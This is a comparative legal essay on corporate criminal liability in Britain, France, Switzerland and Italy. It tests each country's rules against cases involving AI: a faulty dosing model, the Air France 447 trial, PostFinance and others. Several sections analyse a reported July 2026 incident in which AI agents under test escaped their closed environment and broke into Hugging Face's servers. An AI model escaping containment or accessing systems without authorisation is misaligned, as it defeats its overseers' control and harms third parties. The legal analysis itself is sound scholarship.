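The reforms of 2023 and 2026 still required a guilty person but widened the group of people whose crimes could count as the company's. Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 took its description of senior management from the 2007 Act. If a senior manager committed a listed economic crime within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company committed it too. The list included fraud, theft and money laundering, according to Kingsley Napley's *Corporate criminal liability for all crime*. Under this rule, Barclays could no longer have argued that its chief executive was too junior for the company to be liable for his actions.

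Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, replaced section 196 and extended the rule to every offence. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that the section passed through Parliament quietly and unchanged. The rule is severe in one respect, because a company can be guilty of its manager's crime even if it is the victim, as Osborne Clarke point out.

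A large company can still escape liability because one senior manager must have committed the whole offence. Suppose an AI developer falsely tells British customers that its new model has passed every safety test. At a start-up with ten employees, the founder ran the tests, saw the failures and wrote the advertisement, so both the founder and the company have committed fraud. At a developer with 5,000 employees, one team ran the tests, another summarised the results, a third wrote the advertisement, and a vice-president approved it in good faith. Both companies made the same false claim, but no senior manager at the larger one was dishonest, so section 250 does not apply to it.

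It is also unclear whether section 250 provides a new route to manslaughter. Kingsley Napley argue that a company can now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if a senior manager is. But section 20 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* abolished that offence for corporations. Prosecutors could reply that section 250, the later law, makes the company guilty of any offence the manager committed, and that managers can still commit gross negligence manslaughter. The defence could argue that Parliament is unlikely to have revived an abolished offence without mentioning it. The section is too new for the courts to have settled the point.

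### Failure to prevent fraud

By contrast, section 199 of the 2023 Act, in force since 1 September 2025, applies only to large organisations, meaning those that meet at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Such an organisation is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else providing services on its behalf commits a listed fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

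The offender can be of any rank, and prosecutors need not charge or convict them. Suppose that one of the people who summarised the test results at the large developer deliberately left out the failures to help the company sell the model. That person is too junior for section 250 to apply, but the company can be guilty under section 199, even if nobody can tell which member of the team did it. If every omission was an honest mistake, there was no fraud, so the company is not guilty under section 199.

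That limit matters more for AI than for bribery or fraud, because software can do harm without anyone committing a crime. A failure-to-prevent offence for AI would have to define the underlying event differently.

### A death traced to a model

Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys an AI system that calculates drug doses. The developer's testers have found that it occasionally misplaces a decimal point, but they rate the fault as minor because they expect a pharmacist to check every dose. The sales team, which has not seen the test results, tells hospitals that no check is necessary. The executives approve the release after reading a short summary. The system recommends ten times the correct dose for a child, a nurse gives it, and the child dies.

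The 2007 Act fits these facts better than any other rule described here. Prosecutors could combine the testers' assumption, the sales team's ignorance and the executives' failure to connect the two, even though no individual was grossly negligent. Supplying goods or services can create the necessary duty of care. The judge, not the jury, would decide whether the developer owed that duty to a patient it had never dealt with. The duty should be easier to establish for a product sold to hospitals than for a general chatbot that somebody asked about medicine.

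The jury would then have to decide whether the breach was gross. Prosecutors often rely on experts who compare the defendant with published guidance and industry standards. If rival developers tested their systems no better, this developer could use the argument that helped P&O. But the Act's test is what can "reasonably be expected", and a jury may conclude that a whole industry has been careless.

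Prosecutors could more easily prove senior management's role if the executives had asked for short summaries, or had decided that testers and sales staff need not talk to each other. A single mistake by one executive might not be enough, because the offence concerns how senior managers organise activities.

Causation could be the hardest part. Prosecutors must prove that the child would have survived but for the gross breach. In 2015 an explosion at a wood mill in Cheshire killed four workers. Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution* explains that the prosecution of the mill's operator, Wood Treatment, failed because the explosion might have had an innocent cause. A developer could similarly argue that a careful company might have missed so rare an error. But investigators could check how rare the error was by giving the same patient's details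 to the same version of the model thousands of times, if the developer had kept that version. They can't repeat a mill explosion in this way.

An American developer could be convicted in England because the Act covers companies incorporated anywhere and applies based on where the fatal harm occurs. It would not apply if a London developer sold the same system to a hospital in Lisbon and a child died there.

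Prosecutors would probably add a charge under the 1974 Act, at least if the developer did its work in Britain. They would need to prove only that its business exposed patients to a risk, and the developer would then have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. Selling the system with a known decimal error and advice not to check it would be hard to defend. Section 250 would be much less useful, even if it does cover manslaughter, because the executives had read only a reassuring summary.

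### The Hugging Face break-in under British hacking law

If the servers OpenAI's agents entered in July 2026 had been in Britain, the main hacking law to consider would have been the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Section 1 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that this intent does not seem to have been present, and that Parliament may have left a gap where a developer releases a dangerous system negligently or recklessly.

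Section 3 of the Act covers a person who is reckless about whether an unauthorised act will impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers recklessness about serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy. Both, however, require the person to know at the time that the act is unauthorised, which is nearly the same obstacle as in the American statute. OpenAI's staff authorised a test inside a closed environment and, by the company's account, did not know that the agents had left it.

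Section 250 applies only if a person has committed the offence. CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and Dechert both discuss the extension of corporate liability beyond economic crime, and Dechert specifically includes computer misuse. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) adds that the rule covers some foreign companies, so OpenAI's American base would not necessarily protect it. But an AI agent cannot commit an offence, so it cannot be the guilty senior manager, however much of a company's work it runs.

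British law is also narrower than American law when an employee knew what was happening. If the imagined engineer who watched the break-in and let it continue had committed an offence, OpenAI would be guilty in an American federal court whatever the engineer's rank. In England the company would be guilty only if the engineer played a significant role in running a substantial part of its activities. The head of all model testing might have such a role, but somebody on a night shift would not.

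The 2007 Act could apply only if somebody died. If the escaped agents had shut down a hospital's computers in Manchester and a patient had died as a result, prosecutors could examine how OpenAI's senior managers had organised the tests and consider together what the staff did in May, June and July. They would still have to persuade a judge that a company testing software in California owed a duty of care to a patient in Manchester.

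## Air France flight 447: two companies on trial for manslaughter in France

In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter over the crash of flight 447, which killed 228 people. No individual stood trial with them. English judges would not convict a train operator of manslaughter unless prosecutors first identified a grossly negligent person senior enough to be treated as the company itself. French law also looks for a person behind the company, but the court could convict Airbus and Air France because the law requires much less fault from that person.

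### The crash and what the companies knew

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, entered a storm over the Atlantic. Ice crystals blocked its Pitot tubes, the outside probes that measure airspeed. The Ghana Report's *French court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* recounts that alarms sounded and the autopilot switched off. The pilots mishandled the failure and put the plane into a stall, in which the wings lose lift. It fell into the sea, killing everyone on board.

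Search teams recovered the flight recorders in 2011. France's air accident investigators then focused on the pilots, who had not responded to the stall alerts. Lawyers for the families focused on the years before the flight, when probes of the same type had iced up on other planes, Air France crews had reported such incidents in 2008 and 2009, and the airline and the manufacturer had discussed the problem.

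The case resembles harm from AI more closely than a burst dam does. A company sold a complex machine with a known fault, rated the fault as tolerable, and relied on a human operator to cope when it occurred.

### Fault without proof of cause

Investigating judges dropped the case in August 2019. The families and pilots' unions appealed, and in May 2021 the Paris appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial. At the end of a nine-week trial in 2022, even the prosecutors argued that the evidence was too weak to convict.

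The court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge, Sylvie Daunis, found Airbus negligent in four ways. It had not replaced the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and it had missed a pattern it could have seen by combining reports from several airlines. The cockpit display gave pilots less detail about the failure than the plane was automatically sending to engineers on the ground. Firstpost's *France* adds that Airbus had withheld information from airlines. Air France had done too little to remind its pilots of the earlier incidents.

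Daunis nevertheless held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a crime. Nobody could rule out that the crew would have made the same mistakes with better probes or a clearer warning. But she held the companies responsible in civil law, where French courts can compensate victims for a lost chance of avoiding harm. The families' lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, complained that the court had found the companies "responsible, but not guilty".

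### The conviction of 2026

The prosecution service appealed ten days later, although its own lawyers had not asked for a conviction. Prosecutors did ask for one at the second trial, in the autumn of 2025, and won a conviction on 21 May 2026. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) lists four faults by Airbus and two by Air France.

| Company | Fault | What the court thought would otherwise have happened |
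|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Provided no general cockpit message explaining the source of the failure | The crew would have had an explanation within seconds and could have reacted properly |
| Airbus | Had not introduced its stall recovery procedure | The crew could have regained control, since experts thought the plane recoverable at 35,000 feet |
| Airbus | Kept the failure in the "major" category instead of "hazardous" | The European regulator could have ordered corrections, and the plane could have been kept on the ground |
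| Airbus | Informed airlines late or not at all | Airlines could have improved training in time |
| Air France | Gave pilots missing or unsuitable training for iced probes | The crew could have handled the failure |
| Air France | Made poor use of its crews' reports from 2008 and 2009 | Pilots would have had the information they needed |

The court described each fault as an indirect but certain contribution to the situation that allowed the deaths. The first trial failed on a slightly different question. A court can be certain that poor training helped to leave the crew unprepared for a failing instrument, even though nobody can be certain that a well-trained crew would have saved the plane.

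The list of six faults also weakened the companies' main defence, that the pilots' errors alone caused the deaths. Most of the faults concern what the pilots knew, saw or had practised. If the crew reacted badly because nobody had prepared them, the companies caused those errors. The court rejected the defence and held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Daniele Lamy, who leads the victims' association and lost her son in the crash, said the verdict had rehabilitated the dead pilots.

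Brazil's courts split in much the same way over Samarco and the Mariana dam. In both countries, the two courts broadly agreed that somebody had been careless but disagreed about whether the carelessness had caused any deaths.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) fined Airbus and Air France 225,000 euros each, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings. French law sets a company's maximum fine at five times an individual's, regardless of the company's size or the number of deaths. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Paris court imposed the same fine on the airline Swiftair over a crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people. For Airbus or Air France, the fine amounts to a few minutes of revenue, so any deterrent effect has to come from damage to the company's reputation.

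Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the conviction contradicts the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Jakubowicz, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), said there could be a third full trial if the Court of Cassation faults the judgment.

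### Organs and representatives

Article 121-2 of the Penal Code, in force since 1994, makes companies liable for offences committed "on their behalf, by their organs or representatives". At first this applied only to offences whose text mentioned companies, but since a 2004 reform it has covered nearly all offences. Courts convicted companies and other organisations 669 times in 2002 and 3,140 times in 2015. About one in eight of the 2015 convictions was for unintentionally causing death or injury.

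The *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020*, published by France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, explains the terms "organ" and "representative". An organ is a person or body, such as a chief executive or a board, that the law or the company's own rules put in charge of running or supervising the company. A representative can be an employee far below management, provided that management has delegated powers to them and they have the competence, authority and means to use those powers. A site manager with a written delegation for safety therefore counts as a representative, which makes the French rule wider than the English one under which Tesco escaped liability. The offence is committed on the company's behalf unless the person was acting purely for private ends.

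Prosecutors may charge the company alone, and a court can convict it even if the representative is acquitted. But the judges must still identify the representative, which places France at level 2 of the individual requirement. The company need not be at fault itself, because its guilt is based on what that person did.

### From presuming a culprit to finding one

The Court of Cassation has changed how strictly it requires lower courts to identify the organ or representative responsible for an organisation's offence. It was strict in the 1990s, and in January 2000 it quashed a judgment holding that the state railway, SNCF, had been negligent either "by itself" or through staff who controlled its decisions, because the lower court had not linked the negligence to an organ or representative.

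In 2006 the court relaxed its requirement that judges identify the person at fault. Sollac Lorraine, a steel company fined 15,000 euros for a death, had complained that the judges never said who was to blame. According to Soulier Avocats' *La nécessaire identification de l'organe ou du représentant*, the court answered that the person's identity did not matter if only the company's organs or representatives could have committed the offence. For example, if a factory had no safety plan and only management could have adopted one, prosecutors could infer that someone in management had failed. For a few years France was close to level 3, where the offender must exist but may stay unknown.

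The lawyers Boeringer and Millerand argue that the wording of article 121-2 favours the stricter reading, because it mentions offences committed by particular people. The court returned to that reading from 2011. In *Responsabilité pénale des personnes morales* (2011), it held that judges could not convict a company of manslaughter based on the conduct of two employees without explaining what powers those employees had.

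In 2022 the Court of Cassation ruled on an accident in which a machine for shredding wadding injured a worker. The appeal judges had convicted both the subsidiary that owned the factory and its parent company. The Court of Cassation let the subsidiary's conviction stand because the parent could itself be the subsidiary's organ. It quashed the parent's conviction because nobody had identified the parent's own organ or representative. The subsidiary was therefore guilty through its parent, even though no human being had been named.

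The second ruling, *Crim. 13 juin 2023, n° 22-86.126* (2023), concerned a company that ran a sewage works. The appeal judges had found that the company knew from the day it signed the contract that it could not run the plant lawfully, and had deliberately kept running it. Its director had admitted that the plant did not meet the rules. The Court of Cassation still overturned the conviction, because the judges had not explained why the director counted as a representative. An American court might have found the company's knowledge sufficient.

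The same objection could arise over flight 447. In its published list, the appeal court attributes every fault to "the company Airbus" or "the company Air France" and names no executive or committee. If the full judgment is no more specific, the companies have an argument that has succeeded before. Airbus has not said publicly which points of law it will raise.

### A company guilty where nobody in it is

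An Act of 10 July 2000 separated the company's fault from the individual's. Before it, anyone whose ordinary carelessness contributed to a death could be guilty of manslaughter. Under *Code pénal, article 121-3* (2017), people who did not directly cause the harm, but helped create the situation that led to it or failed to prevent it, are now guilty only if they broke a specific safety duty in a manifestly deliberate way or committed a serious fault (*faute caractérisée*) that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of.

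The Act kept the old standard for companies, which can still be convicted for ordinary negligence by an organ or representative, even if that negligence caused the harm only indirectly.

Suppose an aircraft maker's head of safety reads a batch of incident reports too quickly and leaves a fault in the wrong risk category. She breaks no specific regulation and does not realise how dangerous the fault is. If it later contributes to a crash, she is not guilty of manslaughter, but her employer can be. If she had read a memo predicting the crash and ignored it, both could be guilty. A forklift driver who carelessly runs over a colleague causes the death directly, so ordinary negligence is enough to convict him. But because the driver does not represent the company, his employer is guilty only if one of its organs or representatives was also at fault, perhaps by not training him.

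In the first version, prosecutors must identify the head of safety and prove that she was careless, even though she has committed no crime. French law therefore requires them to identify an individual, as level 2 does, but like level 4 it does not require that individual to be guilty of a crime. This would have solved Ramsey's main difficulty in the PG&E case, although he would still have had to link some of the carelessness to a person with real authority.

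Companies have objected that the law treats them worse than people. In 2017 the Court of Cassation refused to send that complaint to the constitutional court, holding that companies and people are in different situations and that the law may treat them differently. The rule is still odd, because a company's guilt is supposed to reflect an offence by its representative, and in these cases the representative has not committed one. The best defence of the rule is that indirect carelessness by a manager is common and seldom deserves a criminal record, whereas the company has the means to stop many small lapses from adding up to a death.

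### The investigation of X and Grok

Prosecutors have named individuals from an early stage in the Paris investigation of the social network X and its chatbot Grok. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris* (2026) reports suspicions that the platform boosted far-right content, and that Grok posted Holocaust denial and produced sexualised images of women and children. When the inquiry became public in 2025, X denied manipulating its algorithm.

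Prosecutors summoned X's owner, Elon Musk, for questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 7 May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), they handed the case to investigating judges. They asked the judges to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation, a status that comes before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that had the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

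The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported on 28 August that Johanna Brousse, the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling for them to do so in a forthcoming book.

The difference in approach fits the difference in offences. Manslaughter is one of a limited group of French crimes that can be committed through carelessness. Most others require intention, so for an offence such as helping to distribute sexual images of children, prosecutors need to show that somebody at the company knew what was happening. Questioning the people who ran X is the obvious way to find out whether anyone did. A chief executive is also plainly an organ of the company, so prosecutors avoid the dispute about delegated powers that saved the sewage company.

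Prosecutors may have to name a person for the alleged Holocaust denial. The offence is in the press law of 1881, and offences under that law are the main exception to corporate liability in France, so X could not be convicted of it. Prosecutors would have to show that a human being was responsible for words that Grok had composed.

### Prosecuting an AI developer in France

The flight 447 judgment would help prosecutors most where somebody has died. Suppose the British hospital's dosing system, which sometimes misplaces a decimal point, had killed a child in Lyon. The testers who rated the error as minor would probably escape conviction, because they contributed indirectly and through ordinary carelessness. The developer that employed them would not have that protection. Prosecutors could compare the testers' rating with Airbus's decision to keep the iced probes in the "major" category, and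 the sales team's silence with the failure to inform airlines. The developer could hardly blame the nurse for missing the wrong dose, since it had told the hospital that no check was necessary.

Finding the representative would take more work. The chief executive would qualify, as would a head of safety with a written delegation, a budget and the power to veto a release, but not a tester with no authority to stop one. If the developer had never given anyone authority over safety, prosecutors could argue that the chief executive had been negligent in failing to do so.

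Prosecutors would also have to prove that the link between the fault and the death was certain, so their choice of fault would matter. Suppose OpenAI's agents had shut down a French hospital's computers in July 2026 and a patient had died. The failure to act on the late May warning would be a weak basis for the charge, because the agents later got out through a different weakness. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July would be a stronger one, because no agent would have been running without it. Prosecutors would then need to establish who made that decision and what powers that person had.

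French law offers little more than American law for punishing the break-in itself, with nobody hurt. Its hacking offence punishes "fraudulently" entering or staying in a computer system, which requires a person who knew they had no right to be there. The lower standard for companies would not help, because it applies to deaths and injuries.

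## PostFinance and the Swiss and Italian laws on unidentified offenders

French judges can convict a company even if nobody in it has committed a crime, but they must identify the person whose carelessness they attribute to the company. Switzerland and Italy have laws for cases in which nobody can identify the offender. In the PostFinance case, Swiss courts had to decide whether the Swiss law also applies when there is no offender at all.

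### The two paragraphs of article 102

Swiss companies have been criminally liable since October 2003. Legislators wanted to deal with what Swiss lawyers call organised irresponsibility, in which a company divides its work in a way that prevents investigators from tracing a crime to anyone. Article 102 of the Criminal Code, which appears in English and German in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), creates two kinds of liability, each with a maximum fine of 5 million francs (about six million dollars).

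| | Paragraph 1 | Paragraph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes covered | Any felony or misdemeanour committed in the course of the company's business | A short list, including money laundering, bribery, financing terrorism and supporting a criminal organisation |
| The company's failing | Its poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to a particular person | It did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime |
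| If the offender is known | Only the offender is liable | Both can be liable |

Paragraph 1 gives companies a reason to keep good records. Suppose one of five accountants forges invoices to cheat a supplier, and all five use the same password. The company can be fined because nobody can tell which of them did it. With separate passwords, only the forger would be liable. But the paragraph gives the company no reason to prevent the forgery, since it can avoid the fine by giving prosecutors a name. It may also be tempted to name a junior employee when the pressure to cheat came from senior managers.

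Paragraph 2 gives companies a reason to prevent crimes, because they can be punished even when the culprit is identified. But it covers few crimes, not including homicide or hacking. In *Anwendungsprobleme des Verbandsstrafrechts in Theorie und Praxis*, the Swiss law professor Mark Pieth writes that treating economic crimes differently from ordinary ones has turned out to be a problem.

### The PostFinance payout

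In February 2005 two investors transferred five million euros to a Swiss trust company's account at PostFinance, then the financial division of Swiss Post. They had checked with the federal authorities that the company held a licence and believed it would invest the money through a bank, but its managers were running a fraud. On 10 February one of the managers telephoned a post office in Solothurn to say he would withdraw 4.6 million francs in cash, supposedly to buy a gemstone.

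According to the cantonal appeal court's judgment, the Obergericht Solothurn's *Urteil vom 19. November 2015* (2015), a member of the counter staff then asked the compliance department in Bern whether she could go ahead. A compliance officer who had been in the job for just over four months saw that the account held enough money and was not blocked, and said yes. The next day the post office handed over 4,600 thousand-franc notes. The manager's accomplice said she had taken them to Rome and given them to a man called Luciano, and investigators never found the notes.

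Everyone involved thought the withdrawal unusual. PostFinance's rules required customers to fill in a form for withdrawals of 100,000 francs or more, and staff might make enquiries afterwards. Prosecutors objected that no rule required staff to check the money's source before paying it out, however large the amount.

Prosecutors investigated two members of the counter staff for money laundering but dropped the case in 2008, because they could not prove that either had reason to think the money came from a crime. They never opened a case against the compliance officer. They charged Swiss Post under paragraph 2, and in April 2011 a district judge convicted it and fined it 250,000 francs. Paragraph 2 makes a company punishable regardless of whether any individual is, and the judge took this to mean that no individual needed to satisfy every element of the offence. The judge also assumed that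 other members of the compliance department had taken part in the decision and accepted that the money might be criminal.

### Why the courts acquitted Swiss Post

The appeal court acquitted Swiss Post in November 2015. It found no evidence that anyone in the compliance department besides the officer had been involved. Prosecutors had not questioned his superiors and had described him in the indictment as acting alone. The judges also saw no reason why his unnamed colleagues would have had guilty minds when he did not. The customer who collected the cash was a convicted money launderer, but Swiss Post could be liable only if someone within it had committed the underlying offence. Because the court found no such offence, it did not consider whether the rules on cash withdrawals were adequate.

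The Federal Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 11 October 2016. According to the law firm Lenz & Staehelin's *Leitentscheid zur strafrechtlichen Haftung des Unternehmens für Geldwäscherei* (2016), the court accepted that the payout was outwardly an act of money laundering, because cash breaks the paper trail. But the offence also required that someone at Swiss Post knew, or had reason to assume, that the money came from a crime. The judges refused to attribute that state of mind to the company or to a "generic natural person", an imagined employee in place of a real one. In their view, this would have made companies liable without fault, which parliament had deliberately rejected.

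Mondaq's *Corporate Criminal Liability Clarification By The Federal Tribunal* reports that prosecutors had argued that parliament meant paragraph 2 for exactly those cases in which the state could not punish any individual. The court distinguished cases in which the offender cannot be identified from cases in which nobody committed an offence. If one of several compliance officers had recognised the fraud and approved the payout anyway, Swiss Post could have been guilty even if nobody could tell which officer it was. In fact, the only officer who approved the payout suspected nothing, so there was no offence for which the company could be liable.

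Swiss law is therefore at level 3 of the individual requirement. The Swiss court distinguished between an unknown offender and no offender at all, two problems that Brazil's Supreme Court had treated as almost the same in the Petrobras case. The Swiss rule does not require the offender to be blameworthy, so a company could be held liable for a crime by an employee too mentally ill to be punished.

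### Ignorance as a defence

The ruling can protect a badly run company. Prosecutors complained that PostFinance did not require its staff to ask questions about large withdrawals, but this was also one reason the staff knew nothing incriminating. Under stricter rules, the compliance officer might have discovered the fraud. If he had then approved the payout anyway, he would have committed a crime, but the strict rules would have helped Swiss Post defend itself.

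An American court might have decided the case differently. In the Bank of New England case, which also concerned large cash withdrawals, the appeals court accepted that failing to ask questions could itself show flagrant indifference.

The Swiss ruling has a good defence, though. Money laundering requires that a person knows, or should assume, that they are handling criminal money. Convicting a company of it when customers had deceived its whole staff would treat carelessness as equivalent to complicity, and a financial regulator can act against weak controls without calling them money laundering. The lawyers Macaluso and Garbarski called the ruling a welcome clarification in *La responsabilité pénale de l’entreprise après l’arrêt « La Poste Suisse »* (2017).

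The result also depends on whether article 102 makes poor organisation an offence in its own right or merely attributes an employee's crime to the company. Only on the second reading must a court find another crime before it can punish the company. The Solothurn judges had adopted that reading in 2012. According to LawInside, a Swiss site that summarises rulings, the Federal Supreme Court left the question open for years. In 2019, in a dispute over time limits for prosecution, it too decided that article 102 is a rule of attribution.

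Prosecutors have seldom used the article. In *Anti-Corruption 2026*, a guide for practitioners, Hassberger and Connor write that enforcement focused almost entirely on individuals for more than a decade. *Zur Schutznormqualität von Art. 102 Abs. 2 StGB* (2023) cites a similar complaint by the campaign group Transparency Switzerland. The cap on fines may matter less than it seems. In April 2023, prosecutors convicted a company over bribery and ordered it to pay 81 million francs, according to Mondaq's *Company convicted for insufficient compliance measures against bribery*. Most of that was compensation, which the cap does not limit.

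### Italy's Decree 231

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 introduced corporate liability for crimes. The liability is officially administrative, but criminal courts impose it. It applies to a long list of offences that someone in the company commits in its interest or for its advantage. Under article 8, the company remains liable even if nobody has identified the offender or the offender lacked the mental capacity to be punished.

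The official report on the decree gives the example of an offence, complete in all its elements, that must have come from the company's leadership, although the evidence does not show which of several directors committed it. Italian courts have kept to the requirement of a complete offence. In a 2013 judgment involving Citibank, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that acquitting the accused individual does not automatically clear the company, unless the reason for the acquittal is that no offence took place. Italy is therefore at level 3 too.

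A company can defend itself with a compliance programme, which Italians call an organisational model. The programme must identify where crimes are likely to occur and set rules to prevent them, and an independent body inside the company must supervise it. If the offender was a senior manager, the company must prove that its programme was suitable and properly applied, and that the manager got round it by deceit. If the offender was a subordinate, the company is liable only if poor direction or supervision made the offence possible. This can make article 8 awkward to use, because a court that does not know who committed the crime may not know the offender's rank, and therefore which test to apply.

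The leading case on the defence concerns the construction company Impregilo. Its chairman and its chief executive issued false press releases about a subsidiary's finances in the early 2000s. In a ruling published in 2014, the Court of Cassation found the company's programme too weak, partly because nobody independent could check what the two men published. In 2022 it cleared the company. The judges held that a crime does not by itself prove that a programme was bad. A court must assess the programme as things stood at the time of the offence, identify the rule that was missing, and ask whether that rule would have prevented the crime or reduced the risk of it. Impregilo had followed its industry association's guidelines, and the two men had altered figures prepared by the responsible departments.

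Under the *Impregilo* test, a prosecutor could not infer from an AI agent's escape alone that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. But the developer would need a written programme that dealt with the danger before the escape, and evidence that staff had followed it.

### An AI agent's break-in under both laws

If the servers that OpenAI's agents entered in July 2026 had been in Zurich or Milan, the relevant crime would have been unauthorised access to a protected computer, which requires intention in both countries. The crime is on Italy's Decree 231 list, but in Switzerland only paragraph 1 of Article 102 covers it.

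The table assumes that an engineer who saw the break-in and kept the agents running would be guilty of unauthorised access.

| What investigators find | Could the company be liable in Switzerland? | Could the company be liable in Italy? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular engineer kept the agents running | No, because the offender is known | Yes, unless its compliance programme is a defence |
| One of five engineers on a shared login did so, and nobody can tell which | Yes, if poor organisation is the reason | Yes, with the same defence |
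| Nobody at the company knew about the break-in or accepted that it might happen | No | No |

The Swiss result in the first two rows depends entirely on the quality of the company's records. The third row uses OpenAI's account of the facts, under which neither law applies.

Prosecutors might try to move the case out of the third row by relying on a wider idea of intention. In both countries, people also act intentionally if they see that a result is possible and accept it. Mondaq notes that this form of intention can be hard to distinguish from gross negligence.

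Italy's Court of Cassation had to distinguish intent from negligence after a fire at a ThyssenKrupp steel plant in Turin killed seven workers in 2007. The managing director had postponed fire safety work because the plant was going to close. In 2014 the court found him guilty of a crime of negligence rather than intentional homicide, because he had unreasonably trusted that no such fire would happen. The court considered it useful to ask whether a person would still have acted if they had known the result for certain. Whoever restarted OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July would probably have stopped if they had known for certain that the agents would break into another company. That suggests negligence at most, and neither Switzerland nor Italy punishes negligent hacking.

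ThyssenKrupp had to pay a million euros under Decree 231 because the decree's list of offences includes deaths caused by breaking workplace safety rules. A patient's death from a faulty AI system would normally fall outside that category. Paragraph 1 of the Swiss article is wider here because it covers misdemeanours, including negligent homicide. If a dosing system killed a child in Basel because one of the developer's testers had carelessly dismissed a decimal error, and poor records made it impossible to tell which tester, the developer could be liable. The developer could not be liable if none of the testers had been negligent.

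### Whether there is an underlying offence

Most Swiss scholars would say that an unintended break-in is not an offence for which the company can be liable. Their reasoning comes from the dispute over article 102, and the Obergericht Solothurn set it out at length. Matthias Forster argued that without proof of intention, courts could no longer distinguish crimes from conduct that is not criminal. Marcel Niggli and Diego Gfeller objected that dropping this requirement would create liability without fault. Günter Stratenwerth accepted that the offender's personal blame might not matter, but insisted on intention or negligence.

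A few scholars disagreed. One of them, Steinegger, thought it enough that someone had carried out the outward act of the crime. On that view Swiss Post might have been guilty, because a cashier handed over the money. Steinegger's view would help less with a break-in by AI agents, because the agents themselves carried out the outward act. A court would first have to treat their entry into the servers as the act of the staff running the agents. It could not treat an agent as the unknown offender, since the offender has to be one of the company's officers, partners or employees.

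Italian scholars start from much the same position. An article published by Mondaq sums it up as *machina delinquere et puniri non potest* (a machine can neither commit a crime nor be punished). Cappellini's *Reati colposi e tecnologie dell'intelligenza artificiale* therefore considers how far people are liable for negligence when an offence happens through an intelligent machine. Florio (2024) asks whether the programmer, the producer or the user should be responsible, and whether the law needs to make AI itself criminally liable.

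Giovannini (2026), in *Verso un cambiamento della responsabilità algoritmica dell’ente*, places the fault in the company's decision to delegate work to a system it cannot govern. In her view, a company must choose such a system carefully, set rules for when people intervene, and keep supervising it. If the company cannot explain afterwards what the system did, that is itself a sign of poor organisation. It would not be to blame for a failure that nobody could have foreseen with the knowledge of the time.

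Her argument would be useful against a developer whose staff had seen earlier escapes and not followed them up. It explains why the company is to blame, but it does not establish the underlying crime. Giovannini distinguishes the human offender's conduct from the organisational failure that made the offence easier, and Decree 231 requires both. If the agents broke in and no human intended it, the human offender's conduct is missing.

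### Italy's new AI offences

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 made it a crime to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-generated images, videos or voices of them without their consent. This offence does not depend on what an AI system does next, and the law did not add it to the Decree 231 list. In the same law, parliament asked the government to write detailed rules on AI.

The government did so the following year with Legislative Decree 160/2026, which applies from 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* reports that the decree makes companies liable for the deepfake crime and for failures to take AI safety measures. The second offence is in a new article 437-bis of the Criminal Code, which Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato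 in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia* describes as the first general provision on the safety of AI systems.

The draft, which Rinaldini (2026) analysed in *Intelligenza artificiale*, applies to people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use AI systems. They commit the offence if they leave out the technical safeguards or human supervision a system needs and thereby create a real danger to life, physical safety or the security of the state. Intentional offenders face one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to the public or the state. Gross negligence is also a crime, with a lower sentence.

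Prosecutors need not prove that anyone was hurt, or that anyone intended or even expected what the AI did. In the draft, a company's fine ranged from 600 to 1,000 units. Courts set the value of a unit according to the company's means, so the range is roughly 155,000 to 1.55 million euros. They can also ban the company from public contracts or from advertising, but the government decided against letting them shut the company down.

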